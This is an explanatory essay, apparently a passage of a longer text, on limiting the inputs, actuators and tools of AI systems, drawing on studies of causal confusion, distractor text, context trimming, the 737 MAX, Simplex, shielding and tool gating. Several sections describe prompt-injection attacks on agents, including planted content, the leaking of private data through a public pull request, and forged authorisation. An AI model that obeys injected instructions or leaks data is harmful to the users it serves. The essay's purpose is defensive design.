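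The result holds only under certain conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the main conditions: the choice of action must not change the probabilities of the states that determine its success, the decision-maker must later act as it now plans to, and its probabilities must be well-behaved. The guarantee can therefore fail in games against other players. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) adds that a cautious decision-maker that judges each option by its worst plausible average can lose from free information if it has to act on what it learns. The proof assumes that the decision-maker is free to ignore an input, which AI systems often are not.

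Restricting an input can help when an AI system departs from the ideal in one of these ways:

- It has limited data, so its probabilities are rough estimates.
- Processing the input costs time, money or accuracy.
- Conditions change between training and use.
- An adversary writes the input.
- Its objective differs from the designer's, so better information helps it to achieve the wrong thing.

### Limited data

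Suppose a designer has records of 10,000 deliveries and wants to predict which future ones will fail. The simplest method is a table with the failure rate for every combination of inputs. Five yes/no inputs have 2^5 = 32 combinations, so if the deliveries are evenly spread, each combination has about 312 examples. This is enough to estimate a failure rate near 50% with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Fifteen yes/no inputs have 32,768 combinations, with about 0.3 examples for each. Around 74% of the combinations have no examples, so the table has no prediction for them.

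Real learning systems do much better than this. Inputs tend to be correlated, so most combinations rarely occur. Learners also share evidence between combinations. Logistic regression, for instance, gives each input a weight and adds up the weights, so with 15 inputs it estimates only 16 numbers and has 625 examples for each. A neural network has many more parameters, but it also generalises between similar cases.

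But each irrelevant input adds another chance of a coincidental match with the accidents. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 deliveries ended in an accident, and that there are 1,000 irrelevant yes/no inputs, each "yes" half the time. About one of them will be "yes" in all ten accidents by chance, since 1,000/2^10 is close to 1. An ideal decision-maker would suspect a coincidence, because its initial probabilities would reflect how rarely such inputs matter. A learner without that knowledge may treat the input as a warning sign. The chance of such a match depends more on the number of accidents than on the number of deliveries, so the problem is worst for the rare events that matter for safety.

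### Inputs that work in training and fail in use

More data doesn't help if an input stops being a good guide once the system is in use. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies this problem in systems that learn to act by predicting what an expert did in recorded demonstrations. In its example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that receives the dashboard as input can learn to brake whenever the light is on, which matches the recordings well. But on the road the light only comes on after the model has braked, so the model may not brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is removed from the input, the model has to learn to detect pedestrians instead.

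Besides the illustrative example of the car, de Haan and colleagues report results by Wang and colleagues from a driving simulation in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two models with the same architecture learned to drive from overhead images, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
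| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The model with the extra input predicted the expert's behavior better but drove worse, so a designer who compared the models only on recorded data would have picked the wrong one. It did worse on all three driving measures, though the difference in collisions is uncertain on its own because the ranges overlap widely.

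de Haan and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained the same network on the same demonstrations with and without an indicator of the previous action, which in the games was a small number in a corner of the screen. The learners with the indicator needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or failed completely. In the game Pong, they again had a lower error on unseen demonstrations but scored fewer points when they played.

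*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that these tests used simplified environments with an explicitly added misleading input, but argues that a learner that sees a history of observations commonly ends up copying its previous action. A better learning method can sometimes make it unnecessary to remove the misleading input. When *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) repeated such tests, all the standard methods failed with the misleading input, but a method that plans ahead before each action was much more robust.

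Data leakage is a similar mistake, in which a model learns from information that it will not have in use. In the delivery example, a record of refunds would predict failed deliveries almost perfectly, but the company only issues a refund after the failure. Kaufman and colleagues, who gave leakage its standard formal treatment, proposed that an input is legitimate only if its value is known before the prediction. This check is easy to add to an inventory of inputs.

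Leakage is common even in published research. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reviews of machine learning papers in many fields. The reviewers found pitfalls in all 62 radiology papers they examined, in 48 of 71 in clinical epidemiology and in 11 of 58 in software engineering. These counts include other errors, such as overlap between training and test data, so they do not show how often the problem was an illegitimate input.

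### Irrelevant text in a language model's context

A language model processes every sentence in its context, even irrelevant ones. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined how an irrelevant sentence affects a model internally. They gave models prompts such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured the logit of the right answer, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Adding "Germany's capital city is Berlin" in front raised the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8. Adding the irrelevant sentence "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1.

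They traced part of the effect to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. When the irrelevant sentence is present, these heads shift some attention to it and contribute less to the right answer. Blocking about ten heads, or 1% of the total, from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks and largely preserved the benefit of helpful text. The five models were older open models without chat training, so these figures may not apply to current systems.

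Text that resembles the task does much more damage than unrelated text. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added distracting material to problems from 11 datasets and tested seven models. These are some of the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025:

| Added material | Average over 11 datasets | Retail customer-service tasks | Social bias test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 74.8 | 94.0 |
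| Random document | 70.8 | 70.4 | 90.0 |
| Random chat history | 62.5 | 40.0 | 84.0 |
| Misleading text written for the question | 48.0 | 25.2 | 60.5 |

The average is a harmonic mean, so a few low scores pull it down sharply. In Lee and colleagues' results, random text lowered the bias test score by 4 to 10 points, and only the misleading text lowered it to 60.5, although they attribute the fall to random text. They also found that giving the models tools and a multi-step workflow improved results on clean problems but worsened them on noisy ones. The agents treated their tools' output as reliable, and mistakes from one step carried over into the next.

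Agents are also more easily distracted by an extra task when it fits the one they were given. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents that work through a computer's command line. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, but only 50% of those written to fit it. An input filter that removes obviously unrelated text will therefore miss the most harmful material.

Removing most of the misleading text may not be enough either. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave models a question, one document with the answer, and enough other documents to fill 128,000 tokens. They varied the share of misleading documents, which were about the right topic but did not contain the answer. For one model and dataset, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came from the first 10% of misleading documents.

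They explain this with the formula for the attention that the model pays to the right document:

attention = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)·a + p·b + c)

In the model the researchers measured, distractor documents had about 340 times as much pull on attention when all of them were misleading as when all were harmless filler. If 10% of the distractors are misleading, that 10% therefore takes about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors, and adding more misleading documents changes little. Filtering out only some of them also changes little. Cutting the context from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens helped about equally whether the researchers removed misleading or random documents. The kind removed mattered only when almost no misleading documents were left. The researchers therefore recommend keeping misleading documents out from the start rather than filtering them later. They tested only open models on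 question answering.

A longer input can by itself make a model less accurate. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between a problem and its question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the original material word for word for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only spaces. Results for larger commercial models of the time were mixed. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, GPT-4o's score on school mathematics fell 7 points and Gemini's rose 6, while Claude 3.5's score on the multiple-choice problems fell 68 points.

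### Trimming an agent's context

Long inputs also take up memory and processing time, which gives designers a second reason to shorten an agent's context. *Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a GPT-5 agent that split hotel bills into separate items in Microsoft's accounting software. Each of the 50 tasks counted as complete only if the remaining amount was exactly zero.

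| What the agent kept | Tasks completed | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 71.0% | 1.48 million |
| The last five tool calls | 79.0% | 0.54 million |
| The last five tool calls and a summary of some earlier ones | 91.6% | 0.55 million |

This suits the accounting software particularly well because every tool response contains the complete state of a form, so each new response makes the previous ones outdated.

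Old material stays useful for longer in programming. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, ran two coding agents 9,400 times on 100 tasks and deleted different parts of their histories. When they deleted material immediately, before the model had seen it, the agents solved significantly fewer tasks in 19 of 42 comparisons. When they waited two turns, this happened in only 5. Removing the agents' earlier reasoning usually did little harm, but removing their tool output did more.

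The agents often fetched deleted material again. With delayed deletion of tool output, the share of file reads that repeated earlier ones rose to as much as 7.5 times its normal level. If every input token cost the same, delayed deletion would have been cheaper than keeping everything in 26 of the 42 comparisons. But providers charge less for the part of a prompt that repeats the previous one, and deleting earlier output shortens that part. With a typical discount, delayed deletion was not cheaper in any of the comparisons.

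Leaving an input out from the start avoids this problem. In one *SHarP* (2026) case, an agent's context included descriptions of 64 skills it did not need. Removing these and other unused modules shortened the first prompt from 19,706 to 12,953 tokens and cut the total token cost by 32%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that files of background information about a code repository did not make either of two agent families more accurate. A designer can probably leave out such general background until a test shows that it helps, but should be more careful about leaving out the results of an agent's own work.

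### Inputs that an adversary can write

An ideal decision-maker would also benefit from reading an attacker's messages, because it would know how likely each one was to be a lie. Language models are much worse at judging how far to trust a message. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) tested five newer agents with planted material. Average drift, a measure of how much false content sways an agent, was 42.5%, compared with 58.4% for an earlier group of models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted false content best, with a drift of 26.3%, but it entered 58% of the traps designed to misdirect its path through a task. An agent's resistance to one kind of manipulation is therefore weak evidence about its resistance to another.

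A designer can limit who can write the input. An agent that answers questions about a product may need the manufacturer's manual but not the public reviews. An agent that summarises reviews has to read them, so the designer has to limit what else it can read and do, as Meta's Rule of Two requires. Replacing free text with a fixed format also helps where the task allows it, because an input such as a star rating from 1 to 5 cannot contain an instruction, even if the rating is dishonest.

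### Privacy and less detailed sensors

The value-of-information result covers only the benefit to the decision-maker. A camera may help a robot while harming everyone it films. To protect people in such cases, the data minimisation principle in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The designer has to state that purpose before judging an input, as with the task description in a permission inventory. "Adequate" also sets a lower limit, since a system with too little data can make wrong decisions about people.

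A system can comply with least privilege by using a less detailed sensor instead of removing the sensor altogether. For example, a device that detects falls in a bathroom could use a thermal sensor instead of a high-definition camera. The camera delivers about 2 million pixels per image, while a thermal sensor with a grid of 32 by 24 points delivers 768 values, or about 2,700 times fewer. That may be enough to distinguish a person lying on the floor from one who is standing, but the device will make more mistakes than it would with a camera, for example when somebody sits down to dry their feet.

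Another option is to process the images inside the device and send out only a message that somebody may have fallen. This keeps the images away from the company's servers and staff. But an attacker who takes over the device can still watch through the camera, and a software update can change what the device sends. A sensor that never captures the detail gives a stronger guarantee, because software cannot recover detail that was never recorded.

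A voice assistant can listen for its wake word locally and transmit only the command that follows, though it will sometimes mistake other speech for the wake word and transmit a private conversation. A switch that cuts power to the microphone prevents this while the microphone is off.

### Deleting a protected attribute

Designers often remove inputs such as sex or ethnicity to prevent discrimination, although deleting these attributes may not remove the information. Schurz's *The requirement of total evidence* discusses the apparent conflict between this practice and the principle that beliefs should be based on all available evidence, and defends the principle with Good's proof.

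Suppose that half of a firm's applicants are women and that a model no longer sees the applicants' sex. It still sees three yes/no inputs, such as particular hobbies, career breaks or memberships. Each is "yes" for 80% of women and 20% of men, independently of the others. A model that simply goes with the majority of the three identifies the applicant's sex correctly with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

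or about 90% of the time. If all three are "yes", the applicant is a woman with a probability of 64/65, or 98%. Real applications contain many more than three such clues.

Whether the model uses these clues depends on its objective. If it learns to predict whom the firm hired in the past, and the firm favoured men, the clues make its predictions more accurate. The designer wanted the best applicants, but the objective rewards the model for reproducing the old preference. The extra information therefore makes its decisions worse by the designer's standard, even with unlimited data and no change since training.

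Deleting every input that correlates with sex is rarely practical, because nearly all inputs do to some extent and some are legitimate evidence of skill. It is usually better to change what the model learns to predict and to compare its decisions for women and men. This comparison requires data on sex, which the designer deleted from the model's inputs. Least privilege allows auditors to have access to this data without giving it to the model.

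### When removing an input is dangerous

An input that looks redundant may be what protects the system when another input fails. Suppose that a sensor gives a false reading 1% of the time. If a robot has three such sensors that fail independently, and it follows the majority, it acts on a false reading only if at least two fail together. The probability of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

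or about 0.03%. With two sensors, the robot can tell that one of them is wrong but not which one. That is enough for a delivery robot, which can stop and call for help, but not for a machine that has to keep moving. With one sensor, it cannot notice the failure at all, a weakness that contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Sensors of the same kind often fail together. If fog blinds all three sensors at once 0.1% of the time, it causes more failures than all the independent faults combined. Two sensors of different kinds may therefore be safer than three identical ones, and they also detect different hazards. A laser range finder can miss a glass door because the light passes through it, while sonar detects the glass. In a building without glass doors, a robot's records would show that the sonar never made a difference. Somebody might then remove it to save power, which would make the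 robot unsafe in a building that has glass doors.

Software agents need cross-checks as well. An agent that pays invoices could do most of its work with the invoices alone, but if it can also read the purchase orders, it can notice an invoice for goods that nobody ordered. Purchase orders come from inside the company, so reading them adds little exposure to attackers.

The designer can also keep a sensor but disconnect it from the part of the system that would misuse it. A sensor that detects the top of a staircase can stop a robot's wheels directly without feeding into the model that plans its route. The model can't learn a misleading pattern from the sensor, and the robot still stops at the stairs. Similarly, in de Haan and colleagues' car, the designer can leave the brake light on the dashboard for the driver but mask it in the images the model receives.

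### Testing each input by removing it

These considerations conflict, so a designer needs to test what happens without each input. The basic test is to run the system with every input, then repeat the same tasks with one input removed at a time. With 10 inputs, this takes 11 runs, whereas testing every subset would take 1,024.

Blanking out an input in a trained model shows how much that model relies on it, but a model trained without the input might do equally well. To find out whether the task needs the input, the tester has to retrain the system without it. De Haan and colleagues avoided retraining for each set of inputs by training a single policy with random subsets of its inputs switched off. They then ran it with different subsets and used its rewards to work out which inputs to keep. In the two control tasks, this identified the right inputs after a few dozen runs. The method works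 less well when the inputs are mixed together, as in the pixels of an image, and it requires somewhere safe to try out bad policies.

The system has to act during the test, because in the Grand Theft Auto experiment recorded data would have favoured the worse driver. The tester should also measure more than success. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues set a good example for software agents by comparing each configuration with five unmodified runs on the same tasks and recording the number of turns, repeated reads and cost. In several configurations, the agents solved as many tasks as before but took longer. Testers who make many comparisons should also expect some false alarms. With 42 comparisons and 95% confidence intervals, about one would show a significant loss by chance, so the 5 losses with delayed deletion are much weaker evidence than the 19 with immediate deletion.

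The tester then repeats the comparison under changed conditions, such as a failed sensor, bad weather, a new building, or a document with planted instructions. The two sets of results together suggest what to do:

| Normal conditions, without the input | Changed conditions, without the input | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No worse | No worse | Remove it |
| No worse | Worse | Keep it as a backup or connect it to a separate safety check |
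| Worse | Better | Suspect a misleading shortcut or an attack route; restrict the input or retrain without it |
| Worse | Worse | Keep it and reduce its detail if privacy requires |

Removing one input at a time can make two inputs both look unnecessary when each can replace the other. A robot with a laser and a sonar may do equally well without the laser or without the sonar, but removing both would leave it blind. The tester should therefore remove only one input before repeating the whole test, or also test removing inputs in pairs (45 pairs for 10 inputs).

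Testers need to stage rare hazards, for example by putting a glass door in the robot's way. A test on ordinary trips can miss such hazards, just as a log of past use can miss a rarely needed permission, and the sensor that detects them will then look useless.

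## Limiting actuators and software tools

A designer can often calculate in advance the worst outcome an output could cause, because the harm that a motor or a payment tool can do depends on limits that somebody sets. Finding out what happens without a particular input usually requires experiments.

### Six limits on an output

A designer can limit which actions a system can take, how large each one is, how quickly they follow one another, what they act on, and their cumulative total, and can restrict those that can't be undone. The table applies these limits, with illustrative figures, to a delivery robot's wheels and an agent's tool for paying invoices.

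| Limit on | Wheels of a delivery robot | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions exist | Drive forward, turn and stop | Pay an invoice, but not take out a loan |
| Size | 1 metre per second | $500 per payment |
| Rate | Gentle acceleration | 10 payments an hour |
| Target | The corridors of one floor | Suppliers on an approved list |
| Total over time | 2 kilometres per trip | $5,000 a day |
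| Reversibility | No passing through doors that lock behind it | Each payment waits 24 hours, so staff can cancel it |

A limit of $500 per payment does little if the agent can make a thousand payments. The most that can go wrong before somebody steps in is

loss ≤ min(limit on the total, size × rate × reaction time).

Suppose an attacker takes over a payment agent on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, 60 hours later. If the only limits were $500 per payment and 10 payments per hour, the agent could pay out $500 × 10 × 60 = $300,000. A daily limit of $5,000 reduces this to at most $20,000, because the period touches four calendar days. Staff can still cancel the agent's payments from the last 24 hours.

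The list of approved suppliers reduces the risk further only if the agent cannot edit it, because an agent that can add suppliers can pay anyone.

Halving the robot's speed limit cuts both its collision energy and its stopping distance at top speed to a quarter, because both grow with the square of the speed. A 50-kilogram robot has 100 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres per second and 25 joules at 1 metre per second. If braking slows it by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop from the higher speed and half a metre from the lower one.

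### Limited authority in flight control

Aircraft designers have long limited the automatic systems that help pilots fly. Under limited-authority control, such a system can move a control surface through only part of its range, while the pilot can use the full range.

Suppose that a control surface can travel 20° from its neutral position and moves at 10° per second. A fault makes the automatic system drive it to one side, and the pilot responds after 3 seconds. Without a limit, the surface reaches its stop in 2 seconds, so the pilot starts to respond when the deflection is already as large as it can get. With 10% authority, the surface halts at 2° after a fifth of a second and stays there. In general,

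deflection after t seconds = min(authority, rate × t).

A limit on the rate becomes less effective the longer the pilot takes to respond, whereas a limit on authority holds even if nobody responds. If the automatic system can use the full range but moves the surface at only 1° per second, the surface has moved 3° when a pilot responds after 3 seconds. That is nearly as good as the 10% limit, but if a distracted pilot takes 20 seconds, the surface moves the full 20°.

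The drawback of limiting authority is that a system with 2° of authority cannot correct for a gust that requires 5°. Helicopter designers commonly combine a fast actuator that has about 10% of the range with a slow one that can use all of it. The fast actuator handles small disturbances, and the pilot has time to notice if the slow one malfunctions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave a falsely high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). MCAS was conventional software, but a controller trained on data could fail in the same way.

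According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the Boeing 737 MAX's new engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the Lion Air crash. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes how Boeing increased the maximum stabiliser movement MCAS could command from 0.6° in the early design to 2.5°. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, so it would reach the old limit after about 2.2 seconds and the new one after about 9.3 seconds. Boeing assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would respond within 3 seconds. The old limit would have stopped the movement by then, but under the new one the outcome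 depended on what the pilots did.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as a "major" failure, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not have to analyse the possible causes in detail. NTSB notes that pilots evaluated the system again in a simulator after the increase and that Boeing left the rating unchanged. But KNKT found that the simulated movement never exceeded 0.6°. The simulation also moved the stabiliser directly instead of feeding in a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not face the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

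The 2.5° limit applied to each activation separately. If a pilot used the electric trim switches to move the stabiliser back, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would reverse each movement in full.

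The Lion Air captain kept control by doing roughly that. As he handed over to the first officer, an activation moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer brought it back only to 3.6. Further movements added up until the force on the control column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 that regulations allow, and the aircraft kept descending.

MCAS also used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight, although comparing them would have shown that they differed by about 21°. KNKT estimated, from a single failure, that one of these sensors failed about once per million flight hours on the MAX. That rate is acceptable if the result is "major", for which the limit is one per 100,000 flight hours, but it is ten times the limit of one per 10 million if the result is "hazardous". Boeing recorded 25 stall warnings in 240 million flight hours across all 737s,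 mostly due to such sensors, which suggests a rate close to the stricter limit.

An override is a poor substitute for a limit when people first have to work out what is going wrong. The pilots could have stopped MCAS by switching off the electric trim. The crew on the aircraft's previous flight did this and landed safely, but the manuals did not mention MCAS, and the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem.

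KNKT also criticised the airline's maintenance and the crew's communication, so the system's authority was not the only cause. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors, activates once per event, and cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

### Run-time checks on learned controllers

A speed that is safe in an empty corridor may be dangerous near a staircase, so engineers can supplement a fixed limit with a check that depends on where the machine is and what it is doing. Such a check is especially useful for learned controllers such as neural networks, because nobody can test how they behave in every situation.

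The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. In each control cycle:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A checking program predicts where the machine could be by the next cycle if it carries out the command.
3. The program works out whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there.
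4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller takes over until the machine is well away from danger.

For the delivery robot, the simple controller could just apply the brakes. At 1 metre per second, the robot needs half a metre to stop and travels another 10 centimetres during a 0.1-second cycle, so the controller has to brake at least 60 centimetres before the stairs. At 2 metres per second, it has to brake at least 2.2 metres before them.

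The check works with any complex controller, however badly it behaves, because it relies only on the simple one. But it can fail if its own assumptions are wrong. For example, on a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs a full metre to stop and falls down the stairs. The method also needs a safe fallback. A robot can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its simple controller has to be able to fly it.

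Shielding blocks a learned controller's dangerous actions and lets it choose freely among the rest. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced it for reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer builds a simplified model of the machine and its surroundings and marks the unsafe states. Any state where every available action might lead to a marked state is then marked too, and this step repeats until it finds no more. While the system runs, the shield blocks every action that could lead to a marked state.

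Suppose the corridor slopes down just before the stairs, and a robot on the slope may slide onto the stairs whatever it does. The slope is then a lost state, although the robot has not fallen yet. The shield therefore blocks "forward" on the level floor before the slope, but allows "stop" and "turn". A rule that only forbade driving onto the stairs would let the robot drive onto the slope, where it could no longer be sure of stopping.

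The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and large models are hard to compute. Ten variables with ten values each give 10 billion states. Designers therefore tend to shield against a few well-understood hazards, such as collisions, and rely on other methods for the rest.

### Government guidance on AI in industrial systems

Operational technology means the computers that run physical processes, for example in power stations and water treatment plants. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance treats an AI system that gives advice very differently from one that controls a physical process.

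CISA recommends limiting an AI system's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Every process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should set thresholds for switching back. Large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

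The guidance also recommends that the plant push data out to the AI system, so that the system needs no permanent way into the plant's network. In CISA's example, a model with read-only access to a plant's data recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance. If the model is wrong, the company may replace a part too early or miss a fault, but the model cannot change the equipment's settings.

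The guidance gives operators a sensible starting point but few figures, so they still have to choose the thresholds. It also notes that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand, which makes manual operation, its own fallback, least reliable when they need it most. Regular practice would help, but it would reduce the savings that the AI system was meant to bring.

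### Reading, writing and sending in software

Software agents have no control surfaces, but a designer can usually choose between a weaker and a stronger version of a tool.

Read-only access prevents an agent from corrupting or deleting data, so it is a good default for monitoring and advice. The agent can still disclose what it reads. A badly written query can also slow down a database for everyone else, so even a read-only tool may need a rate limit.

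A general shell lets an agent do much more than a fixed function does, because it runs any command the agent writes. Taking away an agent's email tool achieves little if the agent has a shell with network access and a mail password, because it can write a script that sends the message. A fixed function, such as "run the tests for repository A", has a known purpose and may take no arguments. But an agent that can edit the tests can use the function to run any code it likes, so the designer has to restrict the function and the tests together.

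Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes an intermediate option, in which the model writes a program that can call several tools, but only those the developer has marked for this use. In one example, a manager wants to know which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budgets. The program fetches more than 2,000 expense items, adds them up and returns two or three names, so the model doesn't have to read the individual expenses. On complex research tasks, calling tools this way reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. However, a program can repeat a mistake 20 times before the model sees any result. Tools that change something therefore need their own limits on the rate and total number of calls when code can call them.

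Drafting is safer than sending because a person can correct or discard a draft. But a draft is only safe if outsiders cannot see it. Anyone can read a pull request in a public repository before it is accepted, and Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack that leaked private data this way.

The same attack shows the limits of restricting network destinations. A list of allowed addresses stops an agent from sending data to an attacker's own server, but the stolen data went to GitHub, which any coding agent's list would have to include. Where the service allows it, the list should specify the account or repository, not just the website.

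### Efficiency: invalid actions and long tool lists

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and it can waste most of its early attempts on actions that are impossible at that moment. Invalid-action masking removes them. The system gives each action a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b), with the sum over all actions b.

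The mask sets the score of every invalid action to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.

Suppose a system has 1,000 actions, 20 of them valid at each step, and earns its first reward after taking five particular actions in a row. If it starts by choosing at random, its chance of taking those five in order is 1 in 10^15. With a mask that excludes invalid actions, the chance is 1 in 20^5, or 1 in 3.2 million. The gap is smaller in practice because designers reward partial progress, but the number of actions can be much larger. OpenAI's 2018 system for the video game Dota 2 had about 170,000 possible actions per character, of which about 1,000 were valid at a typical moment.

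Some designers leave the invalid actions in place and penalise the system for choosing them. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, by Huang and Ontañón, compares this with masking in a strategy game. Masking continued to work as the map and the number of invalid actions grew, but penalties did not. A mask can also remove actions that are possible but dangerous, such as those a shield would block. Such a mask has to stay in place after training, because the system has had no chance to learn to avoid those actions.

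Language-model agents have a similar problem with long tool lists, since the model has to read a description of every tool it could call. In an example from Anthropic, 58 tools from five services take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has asked for anything. The number of tools is a poor guide to the number of tokens, since GitHub's 35 tools use about 740 tokens each, while Slack's 11 use about 1,900 each.

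Anthropic's remedy is a search tool. The agent initially sees only this tool and perhaps a few that it uses often, and it looks up others when it needs them. In an example with more than 50 tools, this reduced the initial context from about 77,000 to 8,700 tokens. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy also rose:

| Model | All tools listed | With tool search | Share of errors removed |
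|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.0% | 74.0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 88.1% | 42% |

The later model gained fewer percentage points, but its errors fell by nearly the same proportion, so the problem did not disappear as the models improved. However, both models date from 2025, and Anthropic, which sells the feature, gives few details of the tests. Each search also adds a step before the agent can call a tool. Anthropic considers the feature less useful for agents that have fewer than ten tools or use all their tools in every session.

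Tool search makes an agent more efficient without reducing its authority. The full library remains available, so an injected instruction to send an email can still lead the agent to find and use an email tool. A shorter tool list improves safety only if the designer also blocks calls to the tools left off it.

### Giving an agent only the tool it needs next

One way to limit an agent's tools is to fix its plan in advance. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that one component write the whole plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, and that another execute it with only the tool for the current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the executing component has only a calculator during the first step and cannot send email until the next. An injected instruction cannot add a step, but it can still corrupt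 the email's contents.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a stricter version called risk-aware causal gating. For every tool, the designer writes down what the tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is, and what authorisation it requires. Reading has a risk of 0, a reversible change has a risk of 1, and an action that is irreversible, visible to outsiders or moves money has a risk of 4. At each step, the gate does the following:

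1. It finds the sequence of tools with the lowest score that leads from the current state to the goal.
2. It selects the next tool in that sequence.
3. It makes the tool available if the tool is low-risk or the authorisation is on record.
4. Otherwise, it offers the lowest-risk tool that can obtain the authorisation. If there is none, it stops and requests help from outside.

The score of a sequence is

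number of steps + λ × total risk,

where λ sets how many extra steps the designer will accept to avoid a risky tool. With λ = 2, one high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the gate prefers a safe route that is up to seven steps longer.

Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent first gets a search tool, then a tool to read the email, then one to write a draft. It can send the reply only once the system has confirmed the recipient. If the user asks only for a summary, the agent never gets the sending tool.

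Iyer and Babu tested this with 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. They first used a worst-case stand-in for a language model, a simple program that obeyed any injected instruction if the necessary tool was available.

| Tools available at each step | Average number of risky tools | Successful attacks | Tokens per task for tool lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26.00 | 100% | 29,875 |
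| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 3,414 |
| Every tool that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% | 2,464 |
| The next tool on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% | 1,252 |
| The same with risk-aware gating (λ = 2) | 0.18 | 0% | 1,350 |

Choosing tools by keyword saved 89% of the tokens and stopped none of the attacks. Nearly all the saving came from showing only the next tool. The risk gate added about 8% to the token count and stopped the remaining attacks.

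They then repeated the comparison between the last two methods with seven language models. All seven made the harmful call in 25% of the attacks without the risk gate and in none with it. The models completed every task that required authorisation, and the gate increased their average token use from 2,101 to 2,456 per task.

The zero is convincing but unsurprising, since a model can't call a tool that the system withholds. The 25% depends on the design of the test, because Iyer and Babu put a risky shortcut in 20 of the 80 tasks they wrote. Their software also forced some models to choose a tool at each step, which may be why such different models produced identical results. The test provides no evidence on accuracy, because the simple program completed every task even with all 100 tools.

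The method depends on who can grant the authorisation. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge it, the attack success rate rose back to 25%. Some authorisations in the test are also weak. For example, reading an email counts as approval to delete it, although the delete tool appears only if the goal requires a deletion. Once the agent has a tool, the gate doesn't stop it from using that tool with a wrong amount or a misleading message.

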